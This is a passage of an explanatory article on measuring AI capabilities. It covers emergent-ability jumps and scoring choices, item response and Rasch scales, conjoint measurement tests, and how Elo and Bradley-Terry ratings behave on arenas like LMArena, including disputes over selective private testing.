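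Probability is continuous, but it is only one possible scale. A rise from 0.001% to 0.1% is invisible on an ordinary chart of probabilities but multiplies the odds by about 100, so a chart of log-odds might show earlier progress. Baherwani and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier tokens it draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of a few heads from just after the jump into the version from just before it, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. This suggests that the jump reflects a specific change inside the model, at least for these simple tasks.

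### Differences between training runs

Charts of score against model size usually show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly.

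With a single run at each size, a chart could show a sudden jump if the smaller model came from the low-scoring group of runs and the next size up came from the high-scoring group. With other seeds, the same sizes gave a smooth trend. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but average accuracy and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose more gradually. The one real break came when models became large enough for at least some runs to succeed, which happened at a smaller size than the one where most runs succeeded.

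Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had caused the split. They replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's largest loss on any token in the answer, and the two groups remained. They also reset the final layers of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on text that included some MMLU questions. Some runs ended near 0% on MMLU because the model hadn't learned to answer in the required format, and the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The log-likelihood of the answers also fell into separate groups. A model three times as large scored around or above 25% in every run.

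These results weaken both original positions, because a continuous metric didn't remove the split and the size at which a single run jumps is partly luck. An increasing transformation of the scores could shrink the gap between the two groups until they looked like one, but it couldn't move a run across the gap, so the share of successful runs would stay the same. The experiments used small or partly reset models, and few developers could afford to train a leading model 80 times to check for the same effect.

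### Predicting scores on particular tasks

If jumps came only from scoring rules, researchers could predict them by forecasting a smooth quantity and then applying the rule. This has worked better for averages than for single tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted average accuracy across many tasks well, but accuracy on individual tasks much less well. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance, suitably transformed, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the variety of trends as a major obstacle to prediction, since some scores get worse as models grow and others get worse before they improve.

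Smoother measurements can still separate models that all score zero, because a model that can't yet solve a problem may rank the correct choices highly at important steps. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models solutions written by an expert, which could be a person or a stronger model. At each token, they recorded the uncertainty of the model's prediction and how highly it ranked the expert's choice. For 18 models on six difficult benchmarks, the best combinations of these measurements had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so this result doesn't require an interval scale.

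Patel and colleagues also predicted accuracy later in training, using up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of other methods. This supports the claim that all-or-nothing scores hide gradual progress, but it doesn't show that every task improves gradually.

The dispute is now mainly about which jumps reflect changes inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that this question remains open and that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Even Schaeffer and colleagues said they weren't claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test that rescores a task with a continuous measure, uses that measure to predict where the original score should rise, and checks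 the prediction. A break in the continuous measure would be evidence against the mirage explanation. So far, the most detailed evidence of such breaks comes from small models and simple tasks, often over the course of training, whereas the 2022 claim was about much larger models of different sizes.

### What "sudden" can mean on an ordinal scale

A rise is sudden if the score gains more over one range of model sizes than over the ranges around it. This compares differences, so it needs at least an interval scale. The per-step success rate p and the exact-match score p²⁰ put models in the same order, although p rises gradually and p²⁰ jumps. If only the order tells us about capability, both scores represent it equally well, and it isn't meaningful to say either that capability jumped or that it grew smoothly. The mirage argument shows that we can't infer a jump in capability from a jump in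 the score, but a smooth score is no better evidence that capability grew smoothly.

Some claims about thresholds remain meaningful under every increasing transformation of the scores, because equal values stay equal. One example is the claim that models below a certain size were all equally bad at a task and larger ones were better. To support it, evaluators have to show that the smaller models were equally bad. Scores of zero on an exact-match test aren't enough, since a model that gets 5 steps right and a model that gets 19 right both score zero.

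A jump can also be called sudden when a small increase in model size or training compute takes performance from one stated level to another. Both quantities are on ratio scales, so we can say how many times as much of either it takes to go from completing one job in ten to completing nine in ten. In the example where each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss to a quarter, it takes about 170 times as many parameters. If it took only twice as many, the change would be sudden whatever scale the vertical axis used. The answer still depends on the levels chosen. For 20-step jobs, one in ten and nine in ten correspond to success rates of 89% and 99.5% on each step, and someone who grades single steps might choose quite different levels.

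## Log-odds and item response models

Item response models estimate ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. They are the usual way to turn a score that only ranks AI systems into a scale for comparing gains. The success curve used earlier to explain percent correct comes from the simplest of these models, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960.

### The Rasch model

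In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

As before, θ is a system's ability and b is the difficulty of an item, meaning a single question or task. Suppose θ rises from 0 to 1.

| Difficulty of the item | Success at ability 0 | Success at ability 1 | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 15 | 1 |
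| 1 | 27% | 50% | 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 7 | 1 |

The difference in log-odds between two systems is the same on every item because the item's difficulty cancels: (θ₂ − b) − (θ₁ − b) = θ₂ − θ₁. Differences in percent correct depend on the items, as the narrow and split tests showed.

This makes the Rasch model the best case for an interval scale of ability. Ballou (2009) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit is also a convention. Some analysts write the log-odds as D(θ − b) and set D to 1.7, which makes the logistic curve almost identical to one based on the normal distribution, while others set D to 1.

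Many AI benchmarks report only the number of right answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) derives the Rasch model from assumptions that justify this practice, chiefly that the total contains all the information the answers give about a system's ability. Two systems with the same total then get the same ability estimate, whichever items they got right. The model also implies that any two items should be positively correlated across systems. Evaluators can check this, and a negative correlation is a reason to inspect the items for faults.

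### Items with different discrimination

Some items separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item its own discrimination, a:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The two items below both have difficulty 0.

| Ability | Success when a = 1 | Success when a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |

A unit of ability now adds 1 to the log-odds on the first item and 2 on the second, so it multiplies the odds by 2.7 and 7.4 respectively. Which item is harder also depends on the system's ability. The second is harder for a system with ability −1 and easier for one with ability 1.

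Ballou thinks that abilities can have an interval scale even outside the Rasch model, although some of the model's supporters, including Wright, conclude that only Rasch abilities can. On either item in the table, raising ability from −1 to 0 adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0 to 1, so equal differences in ability still have a definite meaning. Ballou cites a 1971 theorem showing that ability can have an interval scale even if the model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a separate factor for each item, provided the data meet some further conditions.

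When systems can guess, equal gains in ability also do not add equal amounts to the log-odds of a correct answer. On a four-option item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a rise in ability from 2 to 3 adds 0.98 to the log-odds, but a rise from −3 to −2 adds only 0.25. An analyst who ignores guessing will underestimate the progress of weak systems.

Supporters of the Rasch model often respond to a poor fit by changing the test. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch's approach to AI evaluation, states that the data must fit the model and not the reverse. It extends the model to place raters, survey questions and the comments being rated on one log-odds scale. In educational testing, according to Ballou, test makers who use the Rasch model plot each item's success curve and discard items whose curves cross the others. The remaining items may form a good scale, but they fit the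 model partly because they were selected to fit it, and the scale may cover a narrower ability than the original test did.

### Equal differences or equal multiples

One can also write the Rasch model without logarithms. Let x = e^θ be a system's strength and let d = e^b be an item's difficulty on the same new scale. The odds of success, e^(θ − b), are then x/d, which gives

p = x/(x + d)

Elo ratings use the same formula with an opponent in place of the item.

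| System | Ability (θ) | Strength (x) | Success on an item with d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| G | 1.10 | 3 | 50% |
| H | 2.20 | 9 | 75% |

Ability rises by the same amount from F to G as from G to H, and strength triples each time. But the difference in strength is three times as large for the second gain as for the first (6 against 2). Both forms of the model give the same probability for every system on every item, so they fit any set of answers equally well. The answers therefore can't show whether the two gains were equal differences, equal multiples or neither.

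"H is three times as strong as G" contains the checkable claim that H's odds of success are three times G's on every item. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) mentions that some researchers consider such statements about odds meaningful. But the ratio of strengths equals the ratio of odds only when D is 1. If an analyst sets D to 1.7, the gap in ability between G and H shrinks to 0.65 and the ratio of their strengths to 1.9, although neither system's answers have changed.

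Ballou uses an invented factory to show how outside information can favour one form over another. The firm rotates 30 workers among 30 machines and knows only the output of each pair. A measurement expert finds she can assign a number to every worker and every machine so that the sum of the two numbers determines the output. Then an engineer with a stopwatch discovers that output is the share of time the worker spends working multiplied by the share of time the machine runs. Suppose three workers are busy 40%, 60% and 90% of the time. On the engineer's scale, the gaps between them are 20 and 30 points. Each step multiplies output by 1.5, so the gaps are equal on the expert's scale, which is the logarithm of the engineer's. Both scales are sound, and the firm has to decide which property of its workers it cares about.

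### The choice of link function

Rescaling the even test with powers of 2 left every success rate unchanged, and rescaling with any increasing function g can do the same. If we replace every ability θ with g(θ) and every difficulty b with g(b), and choose a link function that undoes g, the new model fits the data exactly as well as the old one. Collecting more answers therefore can't distinguish between them.

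Frederic Lord, who wrote the story about football numbers, gave this argument a practical form. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, examined six sets of test data and found that harder items tended to have higher discrimination. He considered this unpleasant and showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale would remove it. Ballou reproduces the transformation from the 1975 version of the paper, which is proportional to

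−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

| Step on the original scale | Size on the original scale | Size on Lord's new scale |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2.05 |

The last step is about three times as large as the first on the new scale, and Lord saw no firm reason to prefer either scale. On this view, the equal intervals of the Rasch model come from the analyst's choice of the logistic curve rather than from the test-takers.

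Ballou quotes other psychometricians with similar doubts. Mislevy concluded in 1987 that an item response model's good fit to the data is not enough to justify claiming more than an ordinal scale. Yen doubted in 1986 that school achievement is a single quantity. A child learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another and the meanings of groups of letters on a third, and it is hard to say how many units apart these achievements would be on a single trait.

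The psychologist Joel Michell objects more generally that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities when they should test this as a hypothesis. In *Finally the breakthrough?*, a post in an online discussion group, Trendler (2011) says Michell wrote that year that there was no evidence that abilities, attitudes or personality traits are quantitative.

### A test for equal intervals

Additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, provides a test of the hypothesis. The test uses only the order of the success rates, so it doesn't assume a logistic curve.

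The theory uses differences between items to compare differences between systems. Suppose a weak system does exactly as well on an easy item as a middling system does on a hard one. The middling system's extra ability then offsets the hard item's extra difficulty. If the middling system also does exactly as well on the easy item as a strong system does on the hard one, the strong system's lead over the middling system offsets the same difference in difficulty, so the two gaps in ability are equal in this sense. But every other pair of items that could be used for the comparison must also show that the gaps are equal, and real data can violate this requirement.

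This requirement constrains the order of the success rates. The simplest constraint, single cancellation, is that if one system does better than another on one item, it must do better on every item, and if one item is harder than another for one system, it must be harder for every system. Items with crossing curves violate the second part. Double cancellation is a further condition on three systems and three items.

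| | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Middling system | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| Strong system | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Success rises along every row and down every column, so the table satisfies single cancellation. It fails double cancellation:

1. The weak system does better on the medium item than the middling system does on the hard one (35% against 30%). The difference in difficulty between the hard and medium items is therefore larger than the difference in ability between the weak and middling systems.
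2. The middling system does better on the easy item than the strong system does on the medium one (80% against 70%). The difference between the medium and easy items is therefore larger than the difference between the middling and strong systems.
3. Adding these together, the difference between the hard and easy items must be larger than the difference between the weak and strong systems. The weak system should therefore do better on the easy item than the strong system does on the hard one. In fact it does worse (50% against 60%).

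If success depended only on ability minus difficulty, no set of abilities and difficulties could produce this table, whatever increasing link function one chose.

Raising the weak system's 50% to 65% would make the table pass, and the order of its entries would then also give some information about the gaps in ability. The strong system does better on the hard item than the middling system does on the medium one (60% against 55%), so its lead over the middling system is larger than the difference in difficulty between those two items. By the first step above, that difference is larger than the middling system's lead over the weak one. The strong system therefore leads the middling one by more than the middling one leads the weak one, on any scale where ability minus difficulty determines success. The Rasch model still would not fit the table, because the middling system's lead over the weak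 one would be 1.35 in log-odds on the hard item and 0.77 on the easy item, but some other link function would.

Ballou uses the theory to answer Lord's argument. Any increasing transformation of a scale preserves the order of success rates, but a curved one breaks the rule that equal gaps in ability offset equal gaps in difficulty. A scale that represents this rule allows only transformations of the form ax + b, so it is an interval scale.

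This is a good answer to the claim that the intervals are purely conventional, but it gives them a rather narrow meaning. On the Rasch scale, raising the chance of success on any item from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 units of ability, however hard the item is. Ballou points out that many people would find this odd if they thought of achievement in terms of how long the item takes to master or how hard the teacher has to work. Like the factory's engineer, they could reasonably choose a different scale, even for data that pass every test.

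### What the tests have found

Human test data rarely contain success rates like those in the table. Each person usually answers an item once, either right or wrong, so researchers must estimate the probabilities before comparing them. Some apparent violations will be due to chance. Ballou also warns that with so little data on each person, statistical checks can miss real violations, and he thinks it highly unlikely that any real test meets the conditions exactly.

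In 2001, George Karabatsos introduced the first method that allows for measurement error. Domingue (2012) improved it in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* and showed that the new version could distinguish data simulated to meet the conditions from data that did not meet them. Results on real tests were mixed. One existing scale that seemed to satisfy the conditions under the older method failed under the improved one.

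In 2011, however, Andrew Kyngdon concluded, as Trendler reports, that reading ability and the difficulty of reading items were both quantitative, based on the answers of 9,909 fourth-grade pupils. Trendler responded that, if so, the items' values should stay the same, within measurement error, whichever group of pupils supplies the data.

These tests need many test-takers. In simulations, *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* found that one method often missed violations with 250 test-takers but worked quite consistently with 1,000. Larger tables also have to meet conditions beyond double cancellation. *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood* (Karabatsos, 2017) introduced a single test for the whole series of cancellation conditions.

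The evidence about AI systems is less direct. Hu and colleagues flagged questions on which stronger systems did worse than weaker ones, and these look like violations of single cancellation. GPQA had so many that it may fail single cancellation, before double cancellation is tested. MATH had few, but a consistent order doesn't establish equal intervals.

Evaluators could run the full tests on AI results. Domingue's (2024) *ConjointChecks* software tests single and double cancellation in any table of right and wrong answers. The main obstacle is having too few systems, since Sun and colleagues had far fewer than 1,000, as did Land. The Open LLM Leaderboard has enough, though close variants of the same system add less information than independent test-takers would. Unlike researchers who test people, AI evaluators can give a system the same item many times, as Hu and colleagues did, and so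 measure its success rate directly.

### How the scale can change a trend

Schools have long used item response scales to measure progress, and how fast pupils seem to progress can depend heavily on the scale's intervals. Ballou reproduces average scores from an American test that its publisher first scaled this way in 1981. In mathematical computation, the average rose by 186 points between first and second grade, by 23 between fourth and fifth, and not at all between eleventh and twelfth. Pupils may have learned less each year. But progress will also seem to slow if harder items take more learning to master and the scale assigns them the same number of units as easy ones.

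The choice of scale can also determine whether one group is catching up with another. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012; final version 2013) studied reading scores in two American surveys. Earlier research had found that the gap between Black and white children was modest when they started school and grew quickly afterwards. Bond and Lang searched for transformations that kept the scores in order but made this growth as small or as large as possible. The table gives the gap in average scores in standard deviations.

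| Survey | Scale | Kindergarten | Third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Childhood Longitudinal Study | Original | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | +0.05 |
| | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | +0.64 |
| Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth | Original | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| | Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 | +0.58 |

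In the second survey, the same answers can show a gap that more than doubles or almost disappears, depending on the scale. Some of these scales are extreme, with long stretches where a higher score makes little difference and a few large jumps. Bond and Lang argue that such a scale isn't necessarily absurd for young children, who may differ mainly in whether they have learned a few important skills, such as recognising letters or words.

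They also tried a less arbitrary rule, choosing the scale on which early scores best predicted later ones. On that scale, the gap in the first survey grew by 0.26 standard deviations, all of it after first grade. In the second survey, where the rule used two different tests, the gap shrank slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19. Prediction is a sensible basis for choosing a scale, but here it did not settle whether the gap was growing.

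In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of schooling that pupils with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant. Years of schooling have a fixed unit, so this conversion removes much of the arbitrariness, but the gap is then in predicted schooling rather than directly in reading.

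These findings don't show that every item response scale is equally fragile. The scores in the first survey were estimates of how many questions a child would have answered correctly on the full test, not abilities on a Rasch scale, and Bond and Lang allowed transformations that a successful cancellation test might have ruled out. Domingue also simulated evaluations of schools and teaching programmes in which the Rasch model was the wrong one. The model compressed the lower end of the scale, but this had little effect on the conclusions.

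The same problem can arise when people ask whether one AI laboratory is catching up with another. Suppose the leader's best system improves from 1 to 2 on a Rasch scale while its rival's improves from −1 to 0.2. The gap narrows from 2 to 1.8 on that scale, but widens by about a third on Lord's alternative scale. The leader stays ahead on both scales, but judging whether the rival is catching up requires evidence that the benchmark's abilities and difficulties are additive, or an outside measure such as the cost of the work each system can do.

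## Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings are based on comparing AI systems with each other instead of scoring them on a set of questions. On a public arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns many of these votes into a rating for each AI model. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

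### From winning odds to ratings

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each competitor a positive strength, π. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

The Bradley-Terry model is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the item, so the odds that A beats B are the ratio of their strengths, π_A/π_B. A competitor of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times for each loss, on average.

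An Elo rating is a logarithm of strength, R = 400 × log₁₀(π) + c, where c can be any constant. Subtracting B's rating from A's removes c and leaves a formula for the odds:

odds that A wins = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

| Rating gap | Odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

Adding 1,000 to every rating changes only c, so every prediction stays the same. A sample leaderboard in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the software that calculates the site's ratings, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,061. The first rating being 6% higher means nothing because the zero is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. The 63-point gap gives odds of 1.44 to 1 in Pro's favor wherever the zero is.

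The ratio of two competitors' strengths is the odds that the first beats the second. Adding 1,000 points to every rating multiplies every strength by about 316, which leaves these ratios unchanged. If the model is right, ratings are on an interval scale and strengths are on a ratio scale, but both represent success in winning.

### Chains of opponents

Any result between two competitors fits the formula, because some rating gap will match it. With three competitors, the model makes a testable prediction. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The odds multiply, so the log-odds add, and the Elo gaps of 120 and 191 points add up to 311. If A beats C by only 3 to 1, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

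Bradley-Terry ratings cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. A then beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 2 to 1. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts even odds in every match. Each voter's preferences are consistent, and the cycle comes from pooling them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to choices made by language models, treating each model as a mixture of perspectives with different orderings.

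Pooling can also break the rule without creating a cycle. Suppose that on hard prompts A beats B at odds of 9 to 1, B beats C at 9 to 1, and A beats C at 81 to 1, as the rule requires. On easy prompts, all three models do equally well. If half the prompts are easy, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Multiplying those pooled odds predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. The error almost disappears when the gaps are small. If the hard-prompt odds for A over B and B over C are 1.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the prediction is 59.9% and the true figure is 59.6%.

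Predictions across long chains of comparisons also depend on the choice of curve. If A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and B beats C at the same odds, the logistic curve predicts that A beats C at 100 to 1, while a model based on the normal distribution predicts about 260 to 1. Comparisons between an old model and a new one that were never matched directly are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models that share many opponents.

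### How well the votes fit

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The votes covered 129 models, which form 8,256 possible pairs, but the ratings have only 128 independent gaps to predict them all. For every pair with enough votes and at least three opponents in common, they calculated the log-odds directly, from the pair's own votes, and indirectly, from each model's results against the shared opponents. They then measured the slope of the direct log-odds against the indirect ones. A slope of 1 means that the indirect log-odds predict the direct ones correctly on average.

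They also fitted ratings with a multiplier on the log-odds between related models. A multiplier above 1 means that votes between these models are more one-sided than their rating gap implies.

| Relation between the two models | Slope | Multiplier without ties | Multiplier with ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.99 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Same laboratory, different generation | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
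| Different sizes of one generation | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Versions of one model | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.19 |

Between unrelated models, the log-odds add up almost exactly on average. But the votes varied about 1.7 times as much as chance would explain, which suggests the rule is less accurate for some pairs.

Between related models, the gap in direct votes is consistently larger than their results against other models imply. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. In Elo points, the direct gap is 105 and the indirect gap is 73. Near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters may be judging them on the few details that differ, with less random variation. Bakshi and colleagues show that the pattern exists but not that this is the cause. Votes from 2025 on newer models gave multipliers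 of 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for models from the same laboratory, though this sample was much smaller.

Equal gaps therefore don't always mean equal odds. A 50-point lead predicts a 57% win rate between unrelated models and about 60% between two versions of one model. Measuring progress only by comparing each version with its predecessor would exaggerate the total improvement, because the newer version wins more often than it would against an unrelated model with the same rating as its predecessor. Correcting for family relations hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, though. It moved the average model by 2.2 points and no model by more than 8, since about 89% of votes were between unrelated models.

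Cycles also seem to matter little on Arena. A rating model that allowed them improved predictions of new votes by at most 0.02%, and it predicted worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs it had not been fitted to. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should still collect direct votes between the two. In simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many were collected.

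Strengths may not predict choices among three responses either. Under Luce's choice axiom, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets, a third option should not change the odds between the first two. Bakshi and colleagues had four AI judges choose among responses from eight models. When the third response came from a near-copy of one of the first two models, rather than from an unrelated model, the odds of the other one beating it rose by about 10%. The near-copy took votes mainly from the model it resembled. Within single prompts, the average effect was about 3% and could have been zero.

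### How arenas calculate ratings

In Elo's original system for chess, both players' ratings change after every game, so the ratings depend partly on the order of the games. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena started with this system and later replaced it with Bradley-Terry. The software now finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, which suits AI models because a fixed version doesn't improve between votes. The fit needs every group of models to have both won and lost against the rest, since a model that won every vote, for example, would have an infinite rating.

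The rating gap between two models depends on how ties are counted. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that Arena counted a tie as both a win and a loss, each with half the weight of a decisive vote. Suppose model A wins 40 of 100 votes, model B wins 20, and 40 are ties. Arena's rule gives A 60 wins to B's 40, a gap of 70 points. Leaving out the ties gives A 40 wins to B's 20, a gap of 120 points.

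The analyst must also choose a zero point. Arena used to set one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* sets the same model at 0, which changes no rankings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyzes the French arena Compar:IA, makes all the ratings sum to zero, so a negative rating means only that a model is below the group's average.

Voters may reward length and formatting as well as content. LMSYS (2024), the group that created Chatbot Arena, therefore added differences in style to the regression:

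log-odds that A wins = (θ_A − θ_B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

Here θ is a model's rating in log-odds units, and β is the estimated effect of a style feature. The first version of style control used the length of the response and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. If A leads B by 70 points and the regression attributes 0.2 of its log-odds advantage to longer responses, the style-controlled gap is about 35 points. Both gaps are based on the same votes, but the 70-point gap predicts who wins with the responses as they are, while the 35-point gap estimates who would win if their measured style were the same. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry, without style control, the default for search systems because style affected those votes differently.

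Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles that appear often, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the fit. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it introduced rankings from reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences. These rankings can include a model without new human votes, but they can reflect users' preferences only as well as the reward models do.

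### Gaps that change while the models stay the same

The mix of prompts affects every rating gap, because model A may beat model B by 3 to 1 on hard prompts but tie with it on easy ones, where voters judge their responses equally good.

| Share of hard prompts | A's share of wins, with ties as half | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| 50% | 62.5% | 89 points |
| 100% | 75% | 191 points |

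Arena reports a similar effect in its own data. Its Expert leaderboard, which uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, separates models more sharply than its Hard leaderboard, which uses about a third of prompts. The mix of prompts on the main leaderboard also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, which would help a model that is good at Russian even if the model itself hadn't changed.

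In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. These battles have longer and harder prompts, more coding, and no ties. They also introduced two biases, one towards the response on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

Ratings also depend on whose votes are counted. Arena removes votes in which the user tried to find out a model's identity, and since September 2025 it has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Such decisions can affect the order near the top of the leaderboard, where gaps are small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing very few votes could change which models ranked highest.

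If log-odds don't add, the rating gap between two models also depends on which opponents they met. Suppose A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and A beats C by 2 to 1, although the first two results imply 4 to 1. The gap between A and C is 241 points if they never meet, 163 points if all three pairs meet equally often, and close to 120 points if almost all the votes are on A against C. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often the site samples each model. That is true only if the rating model is correct. Otherwise, reweighting selects one of several compromises between the conflicting results, and it can't supply votes between models that never met.

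Retiring a model can combine these problems. Singh and colleagues simulated four models that were good at different tasks, with the mix of tasks changing halfway through. Removing one model at the halfway point changed the final order of the four, because its old results still counted but it could not earn new ones on the later tasks. They also found that Arena had, without announcement, almost entirely stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, while officially listing only 47 models as retired.

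### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues' best-known finding was that companies could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this.

The highest of several versions' scores tends to be too high, even if the versions are identical. If ten identical copies each have a rating with a 10-point standard error, the best of the ten will be about 15 points too high on average. To see this in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

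Arena published a reply disputing much of this. Arena pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were consistent with equal performance. It also argued that Singh and colleagues' simulation, which it took to claim a boost of more than 100 points, used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. A surviving copy of the paper from May 2025 gives about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text, but its summary box still gives about 100 points for ten versions.

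The two estimates partly measure different things. The boost from luck shrinks as votes accumulate, and Arena is right that fresh votes remove it. But if the versions really differ, the company also finds the one that Arena's voters like best, and that advantage remains. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That depends on whether the version voters prefer is also the best for other purposes. The version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released for download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

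Singh and colleagues also argued that companies with more models on Arena get more data to train on. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. To test how much this data could help, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. An AI judge compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site.

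| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard would correspond to about 200 Elo points, and it came with no gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one kind of comparison without improving in general knowledge.

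The paper describes the same result as a relative gain of 112%, because 49.9 is 2.12 times 23.5. This percentage depends on the opponent. The odds of winning rose by a factor of 3.2, and the same factor would raise a 50% win rate against another opponent to 76%, a relative gain of only 53%.

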